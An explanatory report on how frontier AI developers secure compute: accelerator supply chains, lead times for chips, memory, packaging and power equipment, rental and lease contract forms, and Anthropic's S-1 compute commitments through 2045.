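# How frontier AI developers buy compute years ahead, and who gets accelerators when demand spikes

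## What must be bought before a developer has usable compute?

Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips called accelerators. They sign contracts for these chips, and for the buildings and electricity needed to run them, years in advance. Buyers without contracts can get only what is left over, which was very little in 2026.

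In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, had trouble finding 64 accelerators. Half the suppliers it asked had sold out, and most had no chips of the kind it wanted coming off contract. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to enter service across the market before August or September. A government laboratory that wanted 24,000 accelerators for the following month would have faced the same shortage. That many accelerators is about 50 megawatts' worth, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and an ordinary size for one of the industry's long contracts. Offering more money would have helped the laboratory only a little, because customers who rented chips by the hour were keeping them despite price rises.

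The laboratory would also have needed more than chips, because compute, meaning capacity that is ready to run work, requires several other things to be in place at the same time.

### Accelerators, and why they come in clusters

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia's H100, for years the industry's standard chip, has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion simple operations a second.

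One such chip is still far too slow for frontier work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 8,000 years to do that many. Epoch AI believes xAI used roughly the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which could finish in a month at that speed, though real clusters run well below it.

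The chips also have to sit close together. In training, each accelerator handles part of the computation and must exchange results with the others at every step, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Running a finished model for users, called inference, can be spread out more easily because separate copies of the model can run in different places. Even then, one copy of a large model may need dozens of tightly linked chips. For the laboratory, 24,000 accelerators scattered over a hundred sites would be a poor substitute for 24,000 at one site.

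### The other layers

A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Memory alone can hold up a project. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 contract prices for two common types were on track to rise roughly fourfold and fivefold on the year, and that server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some operators then slowed or abandoned planned installations, even though they had no problems with their buildings or power.

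Manufacturers assemble the chips into servers and racks. Nvidia's standard GB200 rack is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 GPUs, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI notes that a rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. The laboratory's order would fill about 333 of the Nvidia racks.

That density rules out most existing server rooms. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove the heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips, then release the heat outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. The building has to suit this equipment from the start. It also needs a substation, fibre-optic links and electricity from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on its own gas generation and connect to the grid later. Backup power is usually diesel, and the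 plans for one of the data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 emergency generators.

Running the hardware also takes staff to replace failed parts, keep the network working and divide the machines among jobs. Large AI companies often rent "bare metal", meaning machines with little software on top, because their own engineers can set up and manage the rest. A buyer without such engineers has to hire some or pay the supplier to do the work.

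Some chips therefore sit unused for months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a gap of half a quarter to two quarters. On that assumption, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and had about 3.4 million of them running. Google does not publish these numbers, and the estimate could be far off. But Google is among the most experienced builders in the business, and by this estimate even it owns far more chips than it has running. Constructing buildings and connecting them to the grid takes far longer than installing chips.

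### Who sells to whom

The supply chain begins with chip designers such as Nvidia. Nvidia pays foundries, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture its accelerators, and a few other companies supply the memory. Server makers build the racks. Their largest customers are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others), which own vast amounts of data-centre capacity, use part of it themselves and rent out the rest.

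Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators. They buy chips much as a hyperscaler does, but they often rent the buildings that house them. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) lists more than $16 billion of operating lease liabilities at the end of June 2026.

Developers come at the end of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, rent nearly all their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory receive a share of the compute their parent companies own, and they compete for it with advertising, search and, in Google's case, outside customers.

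These roles overlap. SpaceX's AI unit, which now includes xAI, trains its own models and also owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a direct competitor, as the data centre's user. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. Epoch AI infers from company filings that Microsoft supplied about 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 and OpenAI about 20%. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the neocloud's contract and resells the capacity to an AI developer. The neocloud can borrow more cheaply because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the income. These arrangements make spare capacity harder to find, because the owner of a building, the company that rents the machines in it and the company whose work runs on them may be three different firms.

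### Ways to hold capacity

A buyer can hold compute in several ways, and they differ mainly in how firm a promise it gets.

| Form | Usual length | What the buyer gets | What the buyer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Life of the equipment | Full control of chips and site | Pays up front and bears the loss if the chips lose value |
| Leasing a building | Often a decade or more | Space, power and cooling, but no chips | Owes rent even if its chips arrive late |
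| Multi-year rental | Up to about five years | An agreed number of working accelerators from an agreed date | Pays for capacity it may not use; delivery may slip |
| On-demand rental | By the hour | Accelerators, if any are free | May find none |
| Preemptible rental | By the hour | Accelerators that the owner does not need at that moment | May lose them at short notice |

Contracts make up most of the rental market by value. SemiAnalysis divides them into medium-term deals, which run from three months to about three years, and long-term deals of four or five years. AI developers dominate the long-term deals, where they take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time and have a say in the cluster's design. These contracts usually contain a take-or-pay commitment, which means the customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. With that commitment, a neocloud can show a five-year contract to a bank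 and borrow the money to buy the chips.

Suppliers with plenty of customers have little reason to offer short contracts, which do not help them borrow the way long contracts do. By July 2026 SemiAnalysis knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted full payment in advance.

Suppliers seldom change the posted price of on-demand capacity, so daily changes in demand affect the share of machines in use instead. The listed price can therefore look normal when no machines are available. Preemptible capacity, which Amazon sells as "spot" instances, has the weakest guarantee of availability, but it can still be expensive in a shortage. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot access to each B200, a recent Nvidia chip.

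### Chips, H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars

Companies describe their compute in four units, and converting between them takes some care.

The simplest measure of compute is a count of chips, but chips differ. Analysts therefore often convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its rated 8-bit speed by that of an H100. On this scale, a GB200 counts as 2.53 and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. The measure uses only rated speed and leaves out memory and networking, so two clusters with the same score may perform quite differently on a given job.

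Power has become the usual unit for large deals because it limits how many chips a site can hold. A gigawatt may mean the power for the computing equipment alone (IT power) or for the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally takes facility power to be 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. Companies do not always specify which they mean. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that this was IT power, in which case it would correspond to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

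The table below converts the laboratory's order and one gigawatt of IT power, assuming every chip is a GB200. Epoch AI puts the power per chip at 2,090 watts, including the chip's share of the power used by other computing equipment. The building cost is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the yearly cost comes from Epoch AI's model of a typical site owned by a US hyperscaler.

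| | The laboratory's order | One gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 chips | 24,000 | 478,000 |
| Racks | 333 | 6,650 |
| H100-equivalents | 61,000 | 1.2 million |
| IT power | 50 MW | 1 GW |
| Whole-facility power | 60–70 MW | 1.2–1.4 GW |
| Cost to build and equip | $2.2 billion | $44 billion |
| Yearly cost to own and run | $0.4 billion | $8.5 billion |

The dollar figures for the laboratory are simple proportions, and a small site would probably cost somewhat more per megawatt.

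Figures from real sites support the conversion between power and computing. In late November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre it tracks, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or just under 1.2 million per gigawatt. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, provides about 0.8 million per gigawatt. A gigawatt announced by one company can therefore provide about 50% more computing than a gigawatt announced by another.

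Dollar figures vary more. The yearly cost in the table includes the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment, so it ranges from $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years to $13 billion if it lasts three. Estimates of the building cost also differ. In late 2025 the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia gave a figure of $50–60 billion, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Part of the gap may come from what each counts as a gigawatt. Bernstein's cost of $5.9 million per rack implies about 5,900 racks, fewer than the table's 6,650, which would make sense if its gigawatt includes the cooling. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure assumed more expensive future chips.

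Renting costs more than owning because the supplier needs a profit. In August 2025, before the price rises, GB200s rented for $3.30 per chip-hour, according to SemiAnalysis' surveys. At that rate, the laboratory would have paid about $690 million a year.

### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

News reports often give a single number for a data centre or a deal without making clear whether the capacity exists yet.

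Announced capacity is what a company says it will build, usually at full size. Large sites open in stages, and companies do not always publish the dates. Plans can also shrink. According to Epoch AI, the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin tops Epoch AI's ranking of planned sites at 2,263 megawatts, but it should not reach that size until 2028.

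Estimates can also be too pessimistic. In 2026 a claim spread that half of the US data-centre capacity due that year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, traced it to a Bloomberg article that had not led with the figure, which other outlets then stated more strongly. They reject the claim and recommend checking the filings for each site. That advice is sound, although SemiAnalysis has an interest in giving it because it sells data on the industry.

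Contracted capacity may still be years from use. CoreWeave publishes figures for both its contracted power and its active power. CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) gives 2.9 gigawatts contracted and about 0.59 gigawatts active in the autumn of 2025. A year later it had over 4.6 gigawatts contracted and over 1.7 active, as Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports. In the latest quarter, it signed for more than 900 megawatts and switched on about 200. Before the rest can earn revenue, utilities must turn on the power, CoreWeave must install the racks and customers must accept the result.

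"Contracted" can describe the power a supplier has secured or the service its customers have promised to buy. CoreWeave's gigawatts are power it has secured for its own use as a supplier. CoreWeave reports customer commitments separately, as a "revenue backlog" of about $132.5 billion, and notes that this money depends on its delivering the service.

Operating capacity is what can run today. Outsiders have to estimate most of it from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Its figure for Colossus 2, for example, rose by 300 megawatts during November 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, more than 300 times what the laboratory wanted. Idle time and maintenance typically keep their average draw to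 60–80% of full power, but companies already own or have paid for the idle machines.

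## Why does new capacity take years to arrive?

Suppose the laboratory that could not rent 24,000 accelerators decides to install its own. It has to order the chips and find a building with 60 to 70 megawatts of electricity. Making the chips takes about a year if every factory involved has room for the order. The building and its power supply usually take two to three years, and sometimes much longer. Both jobs can go on at once, so the laboratory can start work when the slower one is finished.

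### Making the accelerators

TSMC first builds the circuits of many chips, layer by layer, on a silicon disc called a wafer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, said in 2021 that this takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Designs have grown more complicated since then, so it probably takes at least as long now.

While the processor is being made, memory makers produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits right beside it in an accelerator. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips, and in 2024 the research firm TrendForce put the time from the first wafer to a finished stack at more than two quarters, which is longer than the processor takes. A gigabyte of HBM also needs roughly three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of standard server memory, according to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz. Until memory makers open new factories, they can produce more HBM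 only by producing less of other memory, which helps explain why ordinary memory has become so expensive too. In August 2026 TrendForce expected supply to stay tight through 2027, and I-Connect007 carried its report that Nvidia was therefore reducing the amount of HBM in Rubin Ultra, a coming accelerator.

The next step is advanced packaging. A packaging company mounts the processor and memory on a thin connecting layer called an interposer, then fixes the assembly to a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that links it to the rest of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association allowed about six weeks for packaging and testing an ordinary chip, a figure best treated as a minimum for an accelerator. Securing packaging capacity is the larger problem. In April 2026 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, described a severe worldwide shortage of advanced packaging, even though TSMC's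 output was growing by 80% a year. Substrates are also short, and most of the new production lines that Nvidia has arranged will not reach full output until 2028.

Server makers then assemble the racks, which takes roughly two to five months for a new product, judging by Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that the system was "ramping into full production", with 150 suppliers in Taiwan alone, and the first volume shipments came in the quarter from late July to late October. An established product should take less time, provided that no part is missing.

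### Preparing the site and the power

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that a data centre can be running in two to three years. The developer has to buy land, obtain permits and agree terms with the local utility before it can safely begin main construction. It can order equipment earlier, and usually should. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Anton McGonnell of the chip company SambaNova, speaking at a conference in November 2026, put the wait for power and cooling equipment at 18 to 24 months. SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for older buildings, so it gains when customers worry about new ones, but his estimate is well below those for the largest electrical equipment.

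The grid carries electricity at high voltage, and large transformers at the site's substation lower the voltage. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for these transformers at 128 weeks in 2025, or about two and a half years. The wait for transformers that connect a power station to the grid is almost three years, according to Tunguz.

A utility also must check whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can, the connection may be ready by the time the building is finished. But some sites need a new transmission line, which the International Energy Agency estimates takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and by then the laboratory's chips would be several generations old.

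Some developers avoid the grid by burning gas on site, as at Abilene, but new buyers now face a long wait for large gas turbines. Tunguz reports that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the main manufacturers, have sold all their production through 2029 and have orders stretching to 2031. A developer that ordered a large turbine in December 2026 could not expect it before 2030. Smaller engines and rented turbines can arrive sooner, but they tend to cost more to run and also need permits.

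### A worked timeline

The table combines these steps for the laboratory, starting from the day it decides to build. Its timeline applies if the factories have room for the order, substrates are ready when packaging begins, and the local grid can supply the site without a new transmission line. The times for permits, power connection and rack installation are assumptions because they vary so much from place to place.

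| Step | Lead time from the evidence above | Starts (month) | Ends (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 14–20 weeks | 0 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | More than two quarters | 0 | 7 |
| Packaging and testing | Six weeks or more | 7 | 9 |
| Server and rack assembly | Two to five months for a new product | 9 | 12 |
| Land, permits and utility agreement | Assumed: 9 months | 0 | 9 |
| Construction | Two to three years, including permits | 9 | 27 |
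| Power and cooling equipment | 18–24 months | 0 | 21 |
| Substation transformers | 128 weeks | 0 | 30 |
| Connecting and testing the power | Assumed: 3 months | 30 | 33 |
| Installing and testing the racks | Assumed: 2 months | 33 | 35 |

The laboratory gets its compute after 35 months because it has to wait for the electrical transformers. If it ordered the racks on the first day, they would be finished in month 12 and sit in storage for 21 months. Producing the chips in half the time would not bring the compute online any sooner.

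The result depends on ordering transformers before the permits are granted. If the laboratory waits for its permits, the transformers arrive in month 39 and work begins in month 44. Ordering on the first day saves nine months, but the laboratory risks paying for transformers it has nowhere to install.

A chip shortage would not necessarily delay this project either. Suppose it starts in December 2026 and no chip factory has room until mid-2028, when several of the new substrate lines should be at or near full output. The racks would then be ready in about month 30, still three months before the power is available.

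A company that already has a suitable building with power is limited by chip supply instead. It could have the same racks working in month 14 if the factories had room, or in month 32 if it had to wait until mid-2028 for a production slot. So a hyperscaler with finished buildings may rightly complain about chips, while a newcomer may rightly complain about electricity.

xAI's first data centre in Memphis is the usual example of how fast a determined buyer can move. In 2024 the company installed about 100,000 GPUs there in 122 days. But it had taken over an existing factory building, it brought in mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power, and it had secured the chips. It skipped the slowest steps in the table, and few buildings of that kind remain for the next buyer to find.

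### Delays and local opposition

A project is delayed when a step takes longer than the company planned for. A long lead time doesn't have to cause a delay, because a company that orders its transformers three years ahead can still open on time.

McGonnell said construction was holding the industry back, and he blamed the time the work takes, limited access to capital and, increasingly, "legislative hurdles", above all in the United States. Anthony says chip companies are therefore looking for space in older telecoms and rental data centres. These sites often have spare power, but most would need expensive changes, such as reinforced floors, to take the newest GPU racks. They would be of little use to a laboratory that wanted 333 Nvidia racks in one place, though they may suit a buyer that only needs to run finished models.

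Local opposition can stop a project at the permit stage. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the land for Project Blue, a large data centre, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. Two months later, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback, and said it would look for another site in the area. Two cases cannot show how common such defeats are, and companies often withdraw quietly before any vote.

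On this timeline, if the laboratory lost its site in month 9 and needed another nine months to secure a second one, construction would end in month 36 rather than month 27. Assuming the transformers suited the new site, they would already have arrived, and the project would finish in month 41 instead of month 35. That is a six-month delay even though no supplier was late. A developer with several sites under way can move its chips to another one, which a single government project could not do.

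### Why money shortens the wait so little

A buyer in a hurry can pay for overtime, air freight and a better place in some queues, but these payments mostly move output from one customer to another. Increasing total output requires new factories or production lines, which very few companies can build. Nvidia buys its memory mainly from three suppliers, and a handful of manufacturers make the largest turbines.

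Expansion is slow even for the industry's richest customer. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times its current level. Kinsus will expand at an existing campus, so it does not need to find a new site. Even so, production is not due to start until the second half of 2027, and the full addition is not due until the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the announcement.

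Suppliers also have good reasons to expand cautiously. Memory makers expanded before the last downturn and then had too much to sell. Tunguz puts the industry's losses from that glut at more than $20 billion and says some producers processed up to 40% fewer wafers. The slump was worst in 2023, just as demand for AI chips was taking off, so the managers now deciding whether to build new factories remember it well. Tunguz quotes Barry Powell of Siemens, which sells electrical equipment to data centres, on the risk: "if you build too much, you're going to get dinged for fixed costs."

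A guarantee matters more to such a company than a high price, as an invented example shows. A substrate maker is considering a new line that costs $1 billion and would bring in $300 million a year, after running costs, when full. The line needs three years and four months of full production to pay for itself, so if demand collapses after two years, the maker loses $400 million. A customer can remove most of that risk by promising to fill the line for four years. Offering 10% more for this year's output doesn't reduce the risk, because the line won't exist this year.

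Tunguz also warns of the "bullwhip effect", in which a moderate change in customer demand causes much larger swings for suppliers further up the chain. Companies order extra when they fear a shortage, suppliers mistake these orders for real demand, and the new factories open after the shortage has passed. He notes that more than $2 billion of new US transformer capacity, along with new memory factories and turbine lines, will start producing in 2027 and 2028. If AI revenue disappoints by then, the owners of these factories will bear much of the loss, so their caution about expanding is reasonable, although it prolongs the shortage.

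### How chip designers secure their own supply

Chip designers deal with this caution by taking on some of the suppliers' risk. They can make a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy a certain amount over several years, or pay the supplier in advance. A prepayment helps pay for the new equipment, and it is safer for the supplier than a promise because the money has already arrived. Chip designers may also fund a supplier's expansion more directly. In return, they reserve some or all of the new output.

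Nvidia announced a large set of such deals on 21 October 2026. 杨 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews.

| Supplier | Product or service | Nvidia's support | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Japan | Substrates | Prepayment of billions of dollars | Three times the current level at one plant, with new output from early 2028 |
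| Unimicron, Taiwan | Substrates | Capacity reservation agreement | New output from the second quarter of 2027, full in mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, South Korea | Substrates | Supply agreement | Some from existing lines at once, more from upgraded and new plants |
| Amkor, in South Korea | Advanced packaging | Multi-year agreement with prepayments | More than 300% growth in interposer capacity by the end of 2028 |
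| KYEC, in the United States | Chip testing | Prepayment of $1.1 billion | Volume production from April 2027 |
| SPIL, Taiwan | Optical parts for networking | Joint expansion plan | About 15-fold growth by mid-2027, then double that by the end of 2028 |

KYEC expects to be testing chips in volume six months after the announcement, whereas Ibiden's new output starts to arrive only after more than a year. Money evidently helps most where a supplier mainly has to buy and install machines. But accelerators need all of these parts and services, so plentiful testing capacity in 2027 will not increase accelerator output if substrates are still short.

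Nvidia aims to have 2.5 times its current substrate capacity within three years, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026). That is growth of about 36% a year, excluding the later Kinsus deal. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, but the two rates are not directly comparable because part of the revenue growth came from higher prices and more expensive systems. Still, the target does not suggest a sudden abundance of chips.

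The October deals followed a July agreement with Amkor that included a prepayment for packaging capacity in the United States (Hsiao, 2026, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*). Together, the July and October agreements with Amkor are worth nearly $3 billion. In November Nvidia added the Kinsus deal and another with SPIL, to which it is contributing billions of dollars for packaging lines in Taiwan. The SPIL expansion runs to mid-2029 (*NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, announcement reprinted by TechPowerUp). AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has also invested in suppliers' capacity (Wang, 2026, *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*). A smaller chip designer that cannot prepay has to compete for the capacity these two leave.

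Nvidia's total supply commitments have grown even faster than its sales. They rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion on 26 July, according to Manufacturing Dive. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the latest figure as $390 billion, more than three times Nvidia's record revenue for the quarter.

Some of this increase reflects higher memory prices rather than more chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the jump to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement", in remarks quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* (2026). She added that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. But the commitments also cover needs several years ahead, and Kress expects demand to exceed supply at least until early 2028.

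If demand fell, Nvidia could be left paying for parts it did not need. It can accept this risk partly because its customers also plan far ahead. Nvidia (2026) announced on its August earnings call that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, more than 80 times as many as the laboratory wanted.

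## How far ahead do frontier developers commit, and to what?

The best public record of a developer's commitments is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before offering shares to the public. Anthropic initially left its total commitments blank and supplied the number in amendments. In the 10 November amendment, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

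About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, roughly a hundred times what the laboratory in the earlier example would have paid to rent its 24,000 accelerators for a year. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The table splits the total into periods and gives a simple yearly average for each.

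| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic spent a total of $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That rate comes to about $39 billion a year, and Anthropic has already signed for roughly three times as much, $117 billion a year, in the late 2020s. If all that money went on accelerators like those in the laboratory's order, it would cover about 14 gigawatts at the cost of owning them, or about 8 gigawatts at the August 2025 rental price. The largest AI data centre running in November 2026 had about 1.2 gigawatts.

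Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts it would need for the 2030s, so the lower average after 2030 doesn't mean that it expects to shrink.

### How early Anthropic signs, and for how long

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. This lead time is much shorter than the laboratory's 35 months and close to the 14 months for a company that already has a finished building. Anthropic can sign that late when a supplier has already begun work on the building and its power supply.

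Anthropic is now starting to take on that earlier stage too, under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land and power, then build and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. The company commits to the building first and orders most of the accelerators later, when it knows better how many it needs and which kind. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) estimates that chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic can therefore reserve the slowest part of a project while leaving most of the money uncommitted. The first of these sites opened in 2026.

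The contracts also vary in length. Chip leases from Broadcom, which designs chips and supplies much of Anthropic's Google-type hardware, last five years, and the big cloud agreements last roughly seven to ten. Some agreements for power and dedicated buildings have initial terms of 20 years, with a price that rises every year, which helps explain why the obligations stretch to 2045. Sometimes Anthropic also bears the cost of the fuel, with no upper limit. If it fills such a site with chips on five-year leases, it will have to replace them three times before the power contract ends. Global Data Center Hub argues that developers could not finance the power plants on easier terms. A lender can repossess chips and rent them to someone else, but a gas plant built for one data centre has few other customers.

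Anthropic made most of these commitments within six months. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion in fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started. Six months later it had $265.6 billion in purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in unstarted leases. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to unexpected demand for two of the company's products, Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past.

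The new contracts came too late to cover 2026. Although Anthropic has commitments stretching to 2045, in the third quarter it took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, equal to about half its total compute bill for the period. Anthropic said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it was a main reason for the quarter's $567 million operating loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

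### What Anthropic must pay whatever happens

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to three hyperscalers. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by mid-2033. These minimums add up to $276.2 billion, a little under a third of the total. Anthropic owes the money "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

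Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must cover any shortfall below the minimum with a "true-up" payment. If it bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon over the life of the agreement, it would owe another $30 billion, subject to some adjustments, and would get no computing in return. Anthropic can end any of the three agreements if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to put it right. It can also remove from the Microsoft agreement any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

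That last term matters because much of the capacity doesn't exist yet, and cloud providers such as CoreWeave earn nothing from it until they deliver. A minimum payment protects them if a customer stops buying, but not if they deliver late. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

The minimums would also pay for much less capacity than companies announce. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes the April 2026 agreement with Amazon as covering up to 5 gigawatts over ten years. But the $110 billion minimum averages $11 billion a year, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt on the cost estimates used earlier. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's own Trainium chips may be cheaper to run and capacity will build up gradually. Still, most of the 5 gigawatts looks like expected future business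 that the minimum doesn't fully cover.

### What depends on somebody else

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments that Anthropic reported on 2 November was conditional or open to termination. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the conditions, most of which concern whether a supplier can provide what it has sold. Lambda, a neocloud, must secure a lease on its building, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Nscale, another neocloud, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money. The agreement with AMD depends partly on price and financing terms.

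About $682 billion, or 76% of the total, was firm on that date. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional remainder was due before October 2027.

Anthropic warns in the amended filing that several suppliers rely on outside lenders to buy chips, and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if those lenders pull back. Elon Musk gave this warning some support on 25 October, when he wrote that debt markets had almost stopped lending to companies whose revenue comes only from AI data centres. He is hardly neutral, since SpaceX competes with the neoclouds in renting out compute and has other sources of revenue. But if he is even partly right, some of the contracts Anthropic counts on for 2028 could fail before any chips are installed, whether or not Anthropic can pay.

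The most flexible large agreement is with SpaceX, which has been renting Nvidia capacity to Anthropic since 2026. It could be worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, but after an initial period ending in early 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. This lets Anthropic leave if it needs less compute, but it also lets SpaceX take the machines back.

Anthropic's total excludes its agreement to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The final cost depends on how much capacity arrives, at what price, and whether both sides meet certain conditions for installing it. Including the estimate would push the total slightly above $1 trillion.

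### Suppliers that lend to their customer

Some of the companies that will receive this money are helping Anthropic raise it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered to invest up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offered to invest up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps that become available as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of compute capacity.

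Broadcom offers Anthropic up to $42 billion in credit to cover rent on leased chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 9% interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash as it accrues. If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion on these terms and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.54 billion.

Much of this support is conditional. Google, for example, can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. The support is therefore most dependable when business is going well, but Anthropic's minimum payments for compute would not fall if it missed those targets.

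### Why other reports give smaller totals

Readers may have seen much lower figures for the same company. Most date from the week of the original filing, when the official total was blank and journalists calculated their own from the contracts described in the text.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in all, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
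| $475 billion | Purchases from cloud companies, without the chip leases |
| $517 billion | Deals made over 11 months, counted before the filing became public |
| $542–567 billion | A $417 billion group of deals plus the TPU estimate of $125–150 billion |
| $750 billion | The cloud purchases plus the chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Probably three separate figures in the October filing, added together |
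| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total in the amendment of 10 November |

Tully's $441 billion is the narrowest figure because it leaves out whatever Anthropic could cancel. It also covers only seven contracts, so it is well below the $682 billion that was firm according to the November count.

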